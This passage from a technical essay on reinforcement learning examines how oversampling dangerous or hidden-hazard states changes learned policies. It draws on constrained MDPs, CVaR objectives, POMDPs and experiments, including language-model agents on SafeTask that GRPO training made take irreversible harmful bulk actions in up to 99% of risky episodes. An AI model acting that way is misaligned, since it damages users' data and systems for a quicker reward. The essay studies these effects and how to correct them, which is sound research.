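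This is an exception to the claim that oversampling changes the policy only where danger is ambiguous. The agent sees every label and stores a separate entry for each, but the best action for a backed-up folder still depends on how many other folders hold the only copy of their files. This is because the states share a single budget for harm, so harm in one state leaves less room for risk in the others.

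Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that the best constrained policy depends on the distribution of starting states. A constrained problem may have no single policy that is best from every state, although Bellman and Dreyfus guarantee one for ordinary rewards. They also warn against treating the task as an ordinary reward problem with λ fixed at its best value. In the 10% mix, for example, λ = 2.1 makes the agent indifferent between deleting and checking an only copy, so the penalised reward alone doesn't determine that it should delete 0.5% of them.

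Fixing λ, however, removes the dependence on the mix, because a constant penalty per lost folder is part of the reward and the proof for ordinary rewards applies again. A developer who wants to keep the budget can instead reweight the enriched episodes to their natural shares when measuring both reward and harm.

Developers of language models use such budgets too. Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores helpfulness and harmfulness separately. It limits the harm averaged over all training prompts, as the formula in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) shows. Very safe answers to some prompts can then offset unsafe answers to others, as Peng, Guo and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024).

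In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and 5, where anything above 0 is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 despite the unsafe answer. If the second prompt made up more than two-thirds of the training mix, the same answers would average above 0 and λ would rise for both prompts.

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a model whose average harm was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the average limit did not make it safer. They then replaced each harm score C with max(C, 0), so that very safe answers could no longer offset unsafe ones. The number of unsafe answers fell. With this change, if the model can meet the limit on every prompt, the mix of training prompts no longer affects how much harm it is allowed on each. Until the model meets the limit on every prompt, the prompts still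 share one λ, and their frequencies can influence training.

### Objectives that look only at the worst episodes

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average reward in the worst fraction α of episodes:

CVaR_α = E[R | R ≤ q_α].

Here R is an episode's total reward, and q_α is the cutoff that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. Changing the training mix can move the cutoff and so change which episodes are counted.

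In the earlier example with α = 5%, enrichment left the agent indifferent between deleting and checking backed-up folders. A small risk turns that indifference into a preference for checking. Suppose deleting a backed-up folder scores 5 instead of 10 in 0.5% of cases, because someone needs the files and has to wait for a slow restore. Deleting is still worth 9.975 on average, against 8 for checking. If the agent checks all only copies and scores 8 on each, the worst 5% of episodes average:

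| Share of only copies | Delete backed-up folders | Check backed-up folders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.3 | 8 |
| 20% | 7.76 | 8 |

At the natural rate, most of the worst 5% of outcomes are ordinary deletions that score 10, so the tail reflects the benefit of deleting as well as the risk. At the enriched rate, folders that are the only copy of their data displace those successful deletions from the tail, while the slow restores stay in it. The best action for a backed-up folder therefore changes from deleting to checking, even though no information is hidden and neither action's effects have changed. Like the shared budget, this is an exception to the rule that oversampling changes the policy only where danger is ambiguous.

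Enrichment can also make such an agent less careful. If the added episodes end in severe losses whatever the agent does, they may fill the whole tail, and the objective then excludes moderate losses elsewhere that the agent could have prevented.

Developers who train on the worst episodes still have a strong reason to oversample danger, because with α = 5% the standard method discards 95% of each batch. The gradient estimate in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014) can include importance weights to allow this. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues oversample risky conditions and weight each episode by the natural probability of its conditions divided by their training probability. They also draw a fifth of each batch at the natural rate and use only those episodes to set the cutoff for which episodes count.

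The weights are limited to between 1/5 and 5 to keep training stable, but this can leave part of the shift uncorrected. In the folder example, the correct weight for an only copy is 0.025. The limit would raise it to 0.2, and the share of only copies in the effective mix would then be nearly 4% instead of 0.5%.

Greenberg and colleagues tested their method in a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses a point per step, up to 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short path takes an average of 32 points from the agent. The short path gives the best average reward, and a longer one gives the best CVaR at 5%. With the standard method, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these fell in the worst 5%, so it never learnt from them. In most training steps, all of the worst episodes missed both the guard and the goal and scored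 −32, so the gradient was zero.

The method starts by learning from the whole batch and gradually narrows to the worst 5%, while oversampling costly guards, and it found the long path. Without the gradual narrowing it failed like the standard method, and without the oversampling it settled on the short path. But the agent observes only its own location, so it cannot see in advance whether a guard is present. The maze therefore combines a tail objective with hidden danger.

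## Hidden danger and the absorbed base rate

If an agent can't see the state, its table has entries for observations instead. Several states may produce the same observation, and the value its entry settles at then depends on how often each of those states occurs in training.

### What Q-learning learns when states look alike

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out what happens to Q-learning in such tasks, which researchers abbreviate as POMDPs. The agent sees an observation X and treats it as if it were the state, while the reward and the next state depend on a hidden state s. They proved that the table still converges with probability 1, but to the solution of a different equation:

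Q(X,a) = Σ P(s|X,a) [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(X′|s,a) max Q(X′,a′)].

The outer sum is over the hidden states that can produce X, and the inner sum is over the next observations X′. R(s,a) is the average reward, and P(X′|s,a) is the probability that the agent sees X′ next. Both describe the task, so they stay the same when a developer changes the training mix.

The remaining term, P(s|X,a), does not. It is the share of training steps with observation X and action a in which the hidden state was s. The Bellman equation has no such term because it uses a separate entry for each state s. The unlabelled folder task ends after one action, so the inner sum disappears and the equation with P(s|X,a) gives the familiar averages of 9.5 and −10.

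The theorem assumes that the agent follows one fixed policy throughout training and tries each action some of the time, and that the hidden states keep recurring. When states are visible, the choice of training policy does not affect the final values. Singh and colleagues argued that no algorithm can make the final values independent of the training policy when states are hidden, because the agent's behaviour affects which hidden states it encounters.

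Suppose an agent can tidy either an office drive, where 0.1% of folders are dangerous, or a laptop, where 5% are, and the folders on both look alike. If it chooses each equally often during training, 2.55% of the folders it sees are dangerous. The learned value of deleting settles at 7.45, which is lower than the value of checking. If it chooses the laptop one time in ten, 0.59% are dangerous, and the value of deleting settles at 9.41, which is higher than the value of checking. A developer who starts more episodes with dangerous folders changes the same term, P(s|X,a), more directly.

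The proof that one policy is best for every mix also fails. It relied on a policy that earns the maximum from every state, and Singh and colleagues showed that such a policy may not exist when states are hidden. In their example, states L and R produce the same observation. Action A earns 100 in L and −100 in R, and action B does the reverse, so neither is best in both states. If L makes up a share q of the cases, A earns 200q − 100 on average and B earns the negative of that. The best action therefore switches from B to A when q rises past one half.

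Confusing just two states can reduce an agent's total reward by an arbitrarily large amount. In another of their examples, action A earns a reward in one state and moves the agent to the other, where action B earns the same reward and moves it back. The wrong action loses the same amount and leaves the agent where it is. With rewards of 10 and −10 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that can tell the states apart earns a discounted total of 100. An agent that always responds to the shared observation with the same action gets at best −80, because it earns at most one reward and then loses 10 on every step. Choosing at random averages 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B and earn at least 80.

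Memory does not always reveal the hidden state, however. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) uses the term *agent-state* for whatever the agent carries from one step to the next, such as the internal state of a recurrent neural network. In *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) proved that when agents learn from an agent-state with a regularised policy, the values they converge to depend on the long-run distribution produced by the training policy. Visit frequency therefore matters here, because the agent-state can leave the true state uncertain.

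### The band of affected observations

Most folders offer some clue, such as a name. Bayes' rule gives the probability of danger after an observation x. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety:

P(danger|x) / P(safe|x) = [P(danger) / P(safe)] × [P(x|danger) / P(x|safe)].

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, which come from the base rate. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if danger is present divided by its probability if danger is absent. If 4% of dangerous folders and 8% of safe ones are named "old_backups", that name has a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

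Oversampling dangerous folders changes the prior odds but leaves the likelihood ratios alone, because dangerous folders have the same names as before and so do safe ones. The prior odds are 0.005/0.995, or about 0.005, at the natural rate and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 at the enriched rate. Enrichment therefore multiplies the odds of danger by about 50 after every observation. (The factor is larger than 40 because the share of safe folders falls at the same time.)

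The action changes only if this moves the odds across the threshold. A 2% probability corresponds to odds of 2/98, or about 0.0204. At the natural rate, the odds exceed this when the likelihood ratio is above 0.0204/0.005, or about 4.1. At the enriched rate, a likelihood ratio above 0.0204/0.25, or about 0.08, is enough. Between 0.08 and 4.1, an agent trained at the natural rate deletes and an agent trained at the enriched rate checks. The following names and their likelihood ratios are made up for illustration:

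| Folder name | Likelihood ratio | Danger at 0.5% base rate | Danger at 20% base rate | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mirror_of_server" | 0.05 | 0.03% | 1.2% | Delete at both |
| "old_backups" | 0.5 | 0.25% | 11% | Changes to check |
| "misc" | 1 | 0.5% | 20% | Changes to check |
| "drafts" | 3 | 1.5% | 43% | Changes to check |
| "originals" | 10 | 4.8% | 71% | Check at both |

Enrichment raises the probability of danger for every folder in the table, but it leaves the action unchanged when the evidence is clear in either direction. Milder enrichment changes the action over a narrower range of likelihood ratios. Raising the share of dangerous folders to 1% only doubles the odds of danger, so the action changes for ratios between about 2 and 4.1, and the policy still deletes a folder named "misc".

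### The same threshold in signal detection theory

Psychologists use signal detection theory to model how people classify ambiguous evidence, such as a faint tone that may or may not be there. It separates an observer's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell the two cases apart, from the *criterion*, the amount of evidence at which the response changes. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the criterion that maximises expected reward. Applied to the folder, their formula puts it at a likelihood ratio of

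β = [P(safe) / P(danger)] × [(10 − 8) / (8 − (−90))].

The last factor is the right action's advantage over the wrong one on a safe folder (2 points) divided by its advantage on a dangerous folder (98 points). The full product is 199 × 2/98 ≈ 4.1 at the natural rate and 4 × 2/98 ≈ 0.08 at the enriched rate. These values are the two ends of the band.

Base rates and rewards enter this formula only as a product, so in a one-step decision, multiplying the odds of danger by 50 has the same effect on the best action as multiplying the 98 points by 50. An agent trained on the enriched mix behaves after every observation as if the natural mix applied and a lost folder scored about −4,870 instead of −90. That is far harsher than −390, the score at which checking a folder with no clue becomes worthwhile. A developer who picked the 20% figure to speed up learning probably didn't intend this effect.

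The number of folders in the band depends on how good the clues are. In the standard model, each folder produces a single number as evidence. The numbers for safe and dangerous folders follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are a distance d′ apart. The best criterion lies (ln β)/d′ from the midpoint between them, so the same change in base rate moves it less when d′ is large. For the folder's rewards, the model gives:

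| d′ | Safe folders checked, 0.5% rate | Safe folders checked, 20% rate | Dangerous folders deleted, 0.5% rate | Dangerous folders deleted, 20% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 98% | 82% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 60% | 38% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 8.5% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

When clues are weak, the agent's action depends almost entirely on the training mix. The agent trained with dangerous folders at their natural rate deletes most of them, which is correct under these rewards because such folders are so rare. When clues are strong, enrichment changes the action for less than 8% of safe folders.

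### The general condition

The same reasoning applies to tasks of any length. Let θ stand for the hidden parameters of an episode, such as whether a backup exists, and let τ be the history of everything the agent has seen and done so far. Jiang and colleagues write the value of following policy π from that point as

V(π|τ) ∝ Σ P(θ) P(τ|θ) V(π|τ,θ).

The sum is over the possible values of θ, and ∝ means the two sides are equal up to a factor that is the same for every policy. P(θ) is how often each value occurs, P(τ|θ) is how probable the history is under that value, and V(π|τ,θ) is the future reward if that value is the true one. Changing the training mix changes only P(θ).

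If the history is possible under only one value, θ⋆, all the other terms are zero, leaving V(π|τ,θ⋆) multiplied by P(θ⋆)P(τ|θ⋆). This multiplier is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which policy is best. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) gives the argument in this form, correcting a slip in the earlier paper, which required P(τ|θ⋆) to equal 1 when it only has to be positive.

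If several values of θ could have produced the history, the training mix determines their relative weights, and the best policy may change. θ can be uncertain early in an episode and known later, so the mix may change the agent's first few actions but not the rest.

The result also requires *shared support*, meaning that the same values of θ can occur in training and in use. Suppose every folder named "archive" in training has a backup, but a few in use do not. The agent never sees a counterexample in training, so it will treat the name as proof of a backup and delete archives without checking. Oversampling other kinds of danger won't correct this.

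Jiang and colleagues use the formula to show how a developer could keep the enrichment without shifting the policy. After a given history, the hidden parameters must have the same probabilities in the training updates as they would in use. One way to achieve this is to redraw them from those natural probabilities at each step and train on the resulting reward and next state. For a folder named "old_backups", the redrawn folder would be dangerous 0.25% of the time, even if 11% of the original training folders with that name were dangerous. Histories can still occur as often as the developer likes. The policy can choose its action after each history independently, so histories play the role of visible states in the tabular proof, and their frequency does not affect the policy. The method requires a simulator that can be reset to a chosen state, and the developer has to know or estimate the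 natural probabilities.

### Memory and checking

An agent that remembers what it has seen can combine clues. If the clues are independent once we know whether the folder is dangerous, their likelihood ratios multiply, while the prior odds enter only once. Suppose each file the agent opens has a likelihood ratio of 2 if it points to danger and ½ if it points to safety. In a dangerous folder where every file points to danger, an agent trained at the natural rate starts to favour checking after three files, while an agent trained at the enriched rate favours it from the start. In a safe folder where every file points to safety, the enriched agent starts to favour deleting after four files. The two agents therefore agree in both cases from the fourth file on. They would take longer to agree if the files pointed in different directions.

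This works only if the agent remembers enough of the evidence. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) analyses agents that act on a fixed window of recent history. It bounds how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible one, using the window length N and a measure of filter stability (how quickly an estimate of the hidden state stops depending on its starting point). In one example, the paper compares the shortfall with 0.7ᴺ, which drops by 30% with each step added to the window and is below 0.03 when N is 10.

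Once a full check reveals whether a folder is dangerous, the base rate no longer affects what the agent does, but it does affect whether the agent checks in the first place. At the natural rate, checking an unlabelled folder deducts 2 points and prevents an average loss of only 0.5, so the best policy is to skip the check and remain uncertain. Jiang and colleagues count such cases as genuine uncertainty because the history leaves the parameter open, even if the agent could have resolved it by checking.

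The base rate also affects which information is worth having. A quick look at the file list might raise an alarm for 90% of dangerous folders and 10% of safe ones. At the natural rate, the agent should delete if there is no alarm and run the full check if there is. This earns 9.74 points on average before any deduction for looking, compared with 9.5 for deleting everything, so the look is worth up to 0.24 points. At the enriched rate, a folder without an alarm still has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, which is above the threshold. The agent should run the full check whatever the quick look shows, so the look is worth nothing. An agent trained on the enriched mix would learn to skip the quick look, even though it is useful in deployment.

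### How a network comes to hold the base rate

An agent can absorb the base rate by averaging its rewards, without using Bayes' rule or being told the rate. If 20% of 10,000 training folders are dangerous, about 80 of the 2,000 dangerous folders and 640 of the 8,000 safe ones are named "old_backups". So 80 of these 720 folders, or 11%, are dangerous, which is what Bayes' rule gives. An agent that averages its rewards for deleting them gets about −1.1. In 10,000 folders at the natural rate, 2 dangerous folders and 796 safe ones have this name, and the average is about 9.7.

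Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why the same thing happens in neural networks with memory. In the kind of meta-learning they study, a network trains on many related tasks so that it can later adapt to a new one through its memory, without changing its weights. Each training episode begins by drawing a hidden parameter θ from a distribution P(θ), and θ then determines what the network observes. The training loss depends on the observations and the network's outputs, but the network never receives θ. To minimise its average loss, the network has to give the output that works best on average across the values of θ that could have produced its observations, weighted by how often each value produces them in training.

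Among training episodes that begin with the same observations, each value of θ appears as often as Bayes' rule predicts from P(θ). The examples are, in their phrase, "implicitly filtered according to Bayes' rule" before the network learns from them. If the network is large enough and training succeeds, its outputs match those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner whose prior is the training distribution. The same holds for a network that learns action values and gradually shifts towards the best actions.

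Predicting the tosses of a biased coin is the simplest case. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally common in training, the best prediction for heads is

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

The added 1 and 2 come from the training distribution. When Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on this task, its internal states closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts that the formula requires.

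In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four tasks in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. They selected tasks for which they could calculate the ideal Bayesian behaviour, trained ten networks on each, and compared them with the ideal over 500 episodes of 20 steps. For the slot-machine tasks, they compared the rewards earned, because several policies can be equally good. The trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the ideal.

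Three of the prediction tasks used the same coin but drew its bias from different training distributions. In one task, all biases were equally common. In another, coins that favour tails were much more common, and the ideal prediction for heads is (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 6). Before the first toss, the ideal prediction for heads is 50% in the first task and 17% in the second. After five heads in a row, the predictions are 86% and 55%, and after fifty they would be 98% and 91%. The networks in each task came close to the ideal for their own training distribution. One of the slot-machine tasks had a similar imbalance. One machine paid out two-thirds of the time on average and the other one-third, and an agent could learn this only from experience.

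A network that closely matches the ideal policy for its training distribution should carry that distribution's base rate into deployment, at least until it has received enough evidence to outweigh it. Mikulik and colleagues did not move a network from one base rate to another, however, and their tasks were small. They note that in more complex tasks, the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, or training may not reach it. When they replaced the recurrent networks with ones that received only a short window of recent steps, performance fell sharply, although in some tasks a window as long as the episode almost completely restored it.

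Developers can also use this effect on purpose. Ortega and colleagues suggest that sampling tasks according to the agent's performance could make agents more sensitive to risk, for instance when the simulator is an imperfect copy of the world. Oversampling dangerous states to make an agent more cautious is a simple version of this idea. For the folder, it amounts to applying the −4,870 penalty only where the evidence is unclear.

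### Adding the hidden variable to the observation

In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) propose that a benchmark's training and test environments should allow a single policy that is optimal in all of them. Changing the background textures in a video game satisfies this principle, because the best move stays the same. Changing gravity in a robot simulator can violate it. The robot observes only the positions and velocities of its joints, and one reading of these doesn't reveal how strong gravity is. If the best movement differs between low and high gravity, no policy that reacts to one reading can be optimal under both. Some policy still has the highest average reward across the environments, but it isn't optimal in every one.

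Their conceptual remedy is to add the hidden parameter to the observation. A policy that receives both the joint readings and the strength of gravity can apply the right rule for each value, so it can be optimal in every environment. The truthful label does the same for the folder, which is why a single policy was best at every danger rate.

Irpan and Song call this option impractical, since developers often can't supply the parameter once the policy is deployed. They point to several substitutes. One team trained a policy with the true parameter, then had a separate model estimate it from recent states and actions during deployment. Another trained a recurrent network under randomly varied physics and found that its memory came to encode the hidden parameters. Many Atari agents receive the last four frames, which is enough in some games.

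An estimated label may reintroduce the base rate. Suppose a separate model reads the file list and marks each folder as "backed up" or "only copy". If that model also trained on the enriched mix, it will mark too many ambiguous folders as "only copy", and an agent that relies on those marks will check them. It would be better for the model to output a likelihood ratio, which doesn't depend on the mix, and for the developer to combine it with the base rate in deployment.

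The developer could also add the danger rate to the observation. The best action for an ambiguous folder depends on the likelihood ratio and the base rate, so a policy that receives both can be optimal at every rate without knowing whether the folder is dangerous. It would have to train on episodes with a range of accurately stated rates. The developer could then oversample danger in training, state the true rate of 0.5% in deployment, and get an agent that deletes the folder named "misc".

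## Experiments with hidden hazards

Jiang and colleagues trained agents on two simulated tasks to test whether the frequency of a hidden condition affects the learned policy. In one, the agent chooses between two fruits without knowing which is right. In the other, it drives on roads with invisible ice.

### A choice between two fruits

The agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open the locked doors between them, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each episode, and the agent's observations don't reveal which. A correct apple earns 3 points, a correct banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns nothing. Neither fruit is dangerous, but the decision has the same structure as the one about the unlabelled folder.

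If the apple is right with probability q, always choosing it earns 3q on average, and always choosing the banana earns 10(1 − q). The apple is the better choice when q is above 10/13, or about 77%. Jiang and colleagues set the true rate at 70%, where the apple earns 2.1 and the banana 3. In a training mix where the apple is right 80% of the time, the apple earns 2.4 and the banana 2, so the apple becomes the better choice.

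The experiments compared three ways of choosing training episodes. Random sampling draws both the rooms and the right fruit at their natural rates. An adaptive curriculum repeats the episodes where errors in the agent's value estimates suggest it has the most left to gain. A corrected version uses the same curriculum for the rooms but redraws the right fruit each time, so that the apple remains the right fruit in 70% of episodes.

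After 200 million training steps, agents trained with random sampling had levelled off at an average score of about 1, and those trained with the uncorrected curriculum had done worst. Agents trained with the corrected curriculum learned to choose the banana whenever they got through the rooms, and they could handle more rooms.

Random sampling used the true rate, so a false base rate can't explain its low score. The researchers had expected it to struggle because the rooms are hard to get through. Comparing the two curricula is more informative. An agent that favours bananas can improve most on episodes where the apple is right, so the uncorrected curriculum repeats those until the apple becomes the better choice in training. Once the agent favours apples, the curriculum repeats banana episodes instead. The share of apple episodes swung widely during training, and the agent never settled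 on the better fruit.

The uncorrected curriculum did less damage when the true rate was 50% or 30%. Those rates are further from the 77% threshold, so it takes a larger shift to change which fruit is best. This agrees with the theory that a change in frequency matters only if it crosses the action threshold. But the experiment tested a mix that kept changing, while a developer who oversamples danger would usually hold the mix steady. The experiment also had no version in which the agent could see which fruit was right.

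### Driving on invisible ice

The second task is a car-racing simulator in which any tile of the track may have black ice. On ice the car can neither accelerate nor brake, and the ice does not appear in the images the agent receives. The agent earns points for each new tile it reaches and loses a little for each time step, so it has to drive far and fast.

Each track has its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1,15) distribution. The average rate is 6.25%. About one track in 28 has ice on more than 20% of its tiles on average, and only about one in 2,000 has a rate above 40%. The researchers trained the agents for 5 million steps and then tested them on models of Formula 1 circuits, which are longer and more complex than the training tracks. The scores below are averages over ten training runs, with standard errors:

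| Ice rate in the test | Random sampling | Uncorrected curriculum | Curriculum with true ice rate | Curriculum with resampled ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,15), the true distribution | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

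The uncorrected curriculum scored 75 points lower at the true distribution than the curriculum with the true ice rate. It showed the agent less ice than either random sampling or the curriculum with the true rate did, so the lower score was not a result of too much icy practice making the agent timid. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected curriculum favoured ice-free tracks because the higher scores on those tracks also increased the estimated room for improvement.

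The uncorrected curriculum's low score is therefore not evidence that oversampling danger makes an agent overcautious. The results at other ice rates don't suggest overcaution either, because an agent that expected too much ice should have had some advantage on very icy tracks, but the uncorrected curriculum had the lowest average at every ice rate. The scores also combine speed and distance, so they don't show whether its cars drove too slowly or slid off the track.

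### Practising on ice without expecting it

The last column of the table uses the redrawing method from the previous section. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice on every tile the car hasn't reached yet. The agent learns from the outcome of its action in this copy, while the original track determines which situations the car gets into.

After N₊ icy tiles and N₋ clear ones, the average ice rate for the redrawn tiles is

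(N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + N₋ + 16).

When a practice track has 40% ice, the copy starts out with ice on 6.25% of its tiles on average, as an ordinary track would. If 4 of the first 10 tiles are icy, the rate for the rest rises to 19%, and if 20 of the first 50 are icy, it rises to 32%. The agent gets plenty of practice at handling slides, but the ice it learns from is only as common as would be expected from the tiles so far.

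With this method the curriculum did include more ice than the others. The extra practice raised the score at 40% ice to 195, from 75 with the curriculum that kept the true rate, and barely lowered the score at the true distribution (616 against 618). The improvements over all the other methods at 40%, 60% and 80% ice were statistically significant.

These results measure the benefit of practice when the agent learns from correctly weighted outcomes. To measure the effect of a false belief, we would need two agents that encounter the same amount of ice, one learning from the actual outcomes and the other from redrawn ones. The uncorrected and resampled curricula differ in this way, but the agent also encountered less ice than under random sampling in one and more in the other.

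The proof that redrawing removes the shift assumes a policy that can act on its whole history. The driving network has no recurrent memory, and its input is an image of the nearby track and a small dashboard, so it may respond the same way on an icy practice track and an ordinary one, even though the redrawn ice differs. Extra icy tracks could then still train it to drive as if there were more ice. The score of 616 suggests that any such effect was small.

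### Rain on a bridge

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) provides a clearer case of oversampled danger leading to caution. The agent has to reach a goal quickly without falling into an abyss. The short route crosses an open bridge, where rain makes the floor slippery and adds random errors to the agent's movements. The agent isn't told how hard it is raining but can infer this from experience.

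An agent trained at the natural rate took the bridge and occasionally fell. The researchers then used a method that finds the conditions with the lowest scores, in this case heavy rain, and samples them more often. The agent switched to the longer, safer route. Unlike the method Greenberg and colleagues used in the guarded maze described earlier, the learning update here did not weight the oversampled episodes back towards their natural rates, so the policy could learn as if heavy rain were more common than it is.

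The method was meant to make the agent more careful so that it would do well in the worst 1% of tasks. The agent's average score remained competitive with ordinary training. When tasks were drawn at their natural rate but the agent learned only from the lowest-scoring ones, it also took the long route, though it learned more slowly. Both methods gave heavy rain a larger share of the updates.

The extra practice may have contributed too. The same paper reports 18 experiments with simulated walking and running robots, whose hidden conditions included body weight and target speed. Oversampling the hard conditions improved the average over the worst 5% of tasks in all 18, and in five it also slightly improved the average over all tasks. A false belief about how common the hard conditions are can't by itself improve on the best policy for the natural mix, so the gains in the overall average must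 come from better learning.

The researchers didn't repeat the bridge task with a rain gauge reading in the agent's observations. If the agent could tell whether it was raining before choosing a route, the theory predicts that oversampling rain would no longer make it avoid the bridge on dry days, provided the agent had enough capacity and was trained to maximize average reward.

### Language-model agents with a hidden hazard

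Dong and colleagues studied a similar problem in language-model agents. Their benchmark, SafeTask, contains 1,295 office and engineering jobs. In almost all of them, the agent can finish in two tool calls by using one bulk action, while the careful route typically takes seven. In the risky version of a job, the bulk action causes irreversible damage.

The risky and safe versions look the same to the agent until it checks. The request, background information and tool descriptions are identical, and the ordinary lookup tools don't reveal the hazard. A reviewing model rejected drafts in which the agent could have inferred the hazard. In the terms of the previous section, everything the agent sees before checking has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the check then works like a truthful label. The experiments therefore didn't vary the hazard's visibility, which was always zero before the check and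 full afterwards.

The researchers didn't vary the share of risky episodes as an experimental factor either. It averages 12.4% on SafeTask and differs between tasks, but so do the penalty for checking and the loss from harm. They also kept only tasks in which acting directly earns more on average than the best safe route. On two other benchmarks, adapted from CAPE-Bench and τ-bench, they fixed the share at 10% and set the penalty for checking so that acting directly scored 0.10 points higher.

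They trained three open models with GRPO, the group-based method described at the start, which maximises average reward. The table shows the share of risky episodes that ended in harm, including the results of their own tail-aware method, TAP:

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SafeTask | 91.6% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | CAPE-Bench | 31.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
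| OLMo-3-7B | SafeTask | 84.8% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | CAPE-Bench | 34.4% | 86.1% | 27.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | SafeTask | 78.9% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | CAPE-Bench | 50.6% | 98.6% | 25.4% |

GRPO made every model more aggressive. We should expect this when acting directly earns more reward on average. An agent trained with dangerous states at their natural rate learns to delete unlabelled folders for the same reason.

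We can estimate what would have happened on CAPE-Bench without the correction weights described earlier, which offset the 40% share of risky training episodes. An agent that acts directly scores about 2 points less in a risky episode than in a safe one, because it misses the 1 point for completing the task and loses another for an ordinary violation. An agent that asks permission, gets a refusal and stops still earns 0.6 of the task's 1 point, so it scores only about 0.4 less. Each extra percentage point of risky episodes therefore favours asking by another 0.016 points. Direct action's lead of 0.10 would disappear at a risky share of about 16%, and at 40% asking would be ahead by 0.38. Oversampling without the correction would therefore have made asking the better policy, but Dong and colleagues didn't run that version.

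They did try a larger penalty, which affects the best action in the folder example the same way as more frequent danger. But when they multiplied all negative rewards by 8 on SafeTask, GRPO still caused harm in 94% to 96% of risky episodes.

GRPO divides each attempt's distance from its group's average score by the spread of scores in the group. A larger penalty also increases the spread, so much of its effect cancels out. In a group of 32 attempts, the advantage of a single harmful one can't go below −√31, or about −5.6, however large the penalty. Groups in which nothing goes wrong still favour acting directly, and at a 2% danger rate about half of all groups contain no risky episode. Enrichment would make such groups rarer, but a larger penalty can't, so the two may have quite different effects under GRPO.

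### What the tail-aware objective changed

TAP keeps the tasks and the danger rate the same but puts more weight on the worst attempts at each request. It converts each score to z, the number of standard deviations above the group average, and weights the attempt in proportion to exp(−2z). In a group of 32, an attempt with a share w of the total weight has an advantage of 1 − 32w.

Suppose the agent acts directly in 29 of the 32 attempts and checks first in the other three. It scores 1 in 26 of the direct attempts, −1 in the three that cause harm, and 0.7 each time it checks. The direct attempts average 0.79, which is higher than the score for checking. GRPO therefore gives them an average advantage of about +0.015 and gives the checks −0.145. TAP gives the direct attempts an average of −0.10 and the checks +0.97, because it puts nearly all the weight on the three harmful attempts. From the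 same experience, GRPO trains the agent to check less and TAP trains it to check more.

TAP reduced harm below its level before training in all six rows of the table, though on SafeTask its agents still caused harm in 57% to 82% of risky episodes. TAP agents completed nearly as many safe tasks as GRPO agents, except for OLMo on CAPE-Bench, which completed 75% with TAP and 85% with GRPO. On the τ-bench tasks, where a customer may withdraw a request at the last moment, Qwen3-8B's harm rate fell from 51% to 3% with TAP and rose to 55% with GRPO. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

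A simpler test used real outcome data. Given a choice between the US stock market, Treasury bills and cash, the agent trained with GRPO chose stocks and the one trained with TAP chose Treasury bills, so TAP reduced the expected annual return from 12.2% to 3.3%. In a choice between planting dates for maize, one date was best both on average and in bad years, and both agents chose it. TAP makes an agent more cautious only when the average and the worst outcomes favour different actions.

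Dong and colleagues' analysis implies that this conflict disappears for a single request if the danger is certain to be present or certain to be absent, as it would be if the request included a truthful label. TAP compares attempts at the same request, so folders labeled "only copy" and "backed up" would fall into separate groups, and the share of each in the training mix wouldn't affect the weights within a group. With an objective based on the worst 5% of *all* episodes, the mix matters even with labels.

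### Frequency and visibility have not been separated

None of these experiments varied both how often a hazard occurred and how well the agent could see it. The fruit and ice experiments changed how often a hazard occurred, but it was always hidden. In the bridge experiment, the agent could always infer the rain equally well. The TAP experiments changed the objective but kept the effective danger rate and the hazard's visibility fixed.

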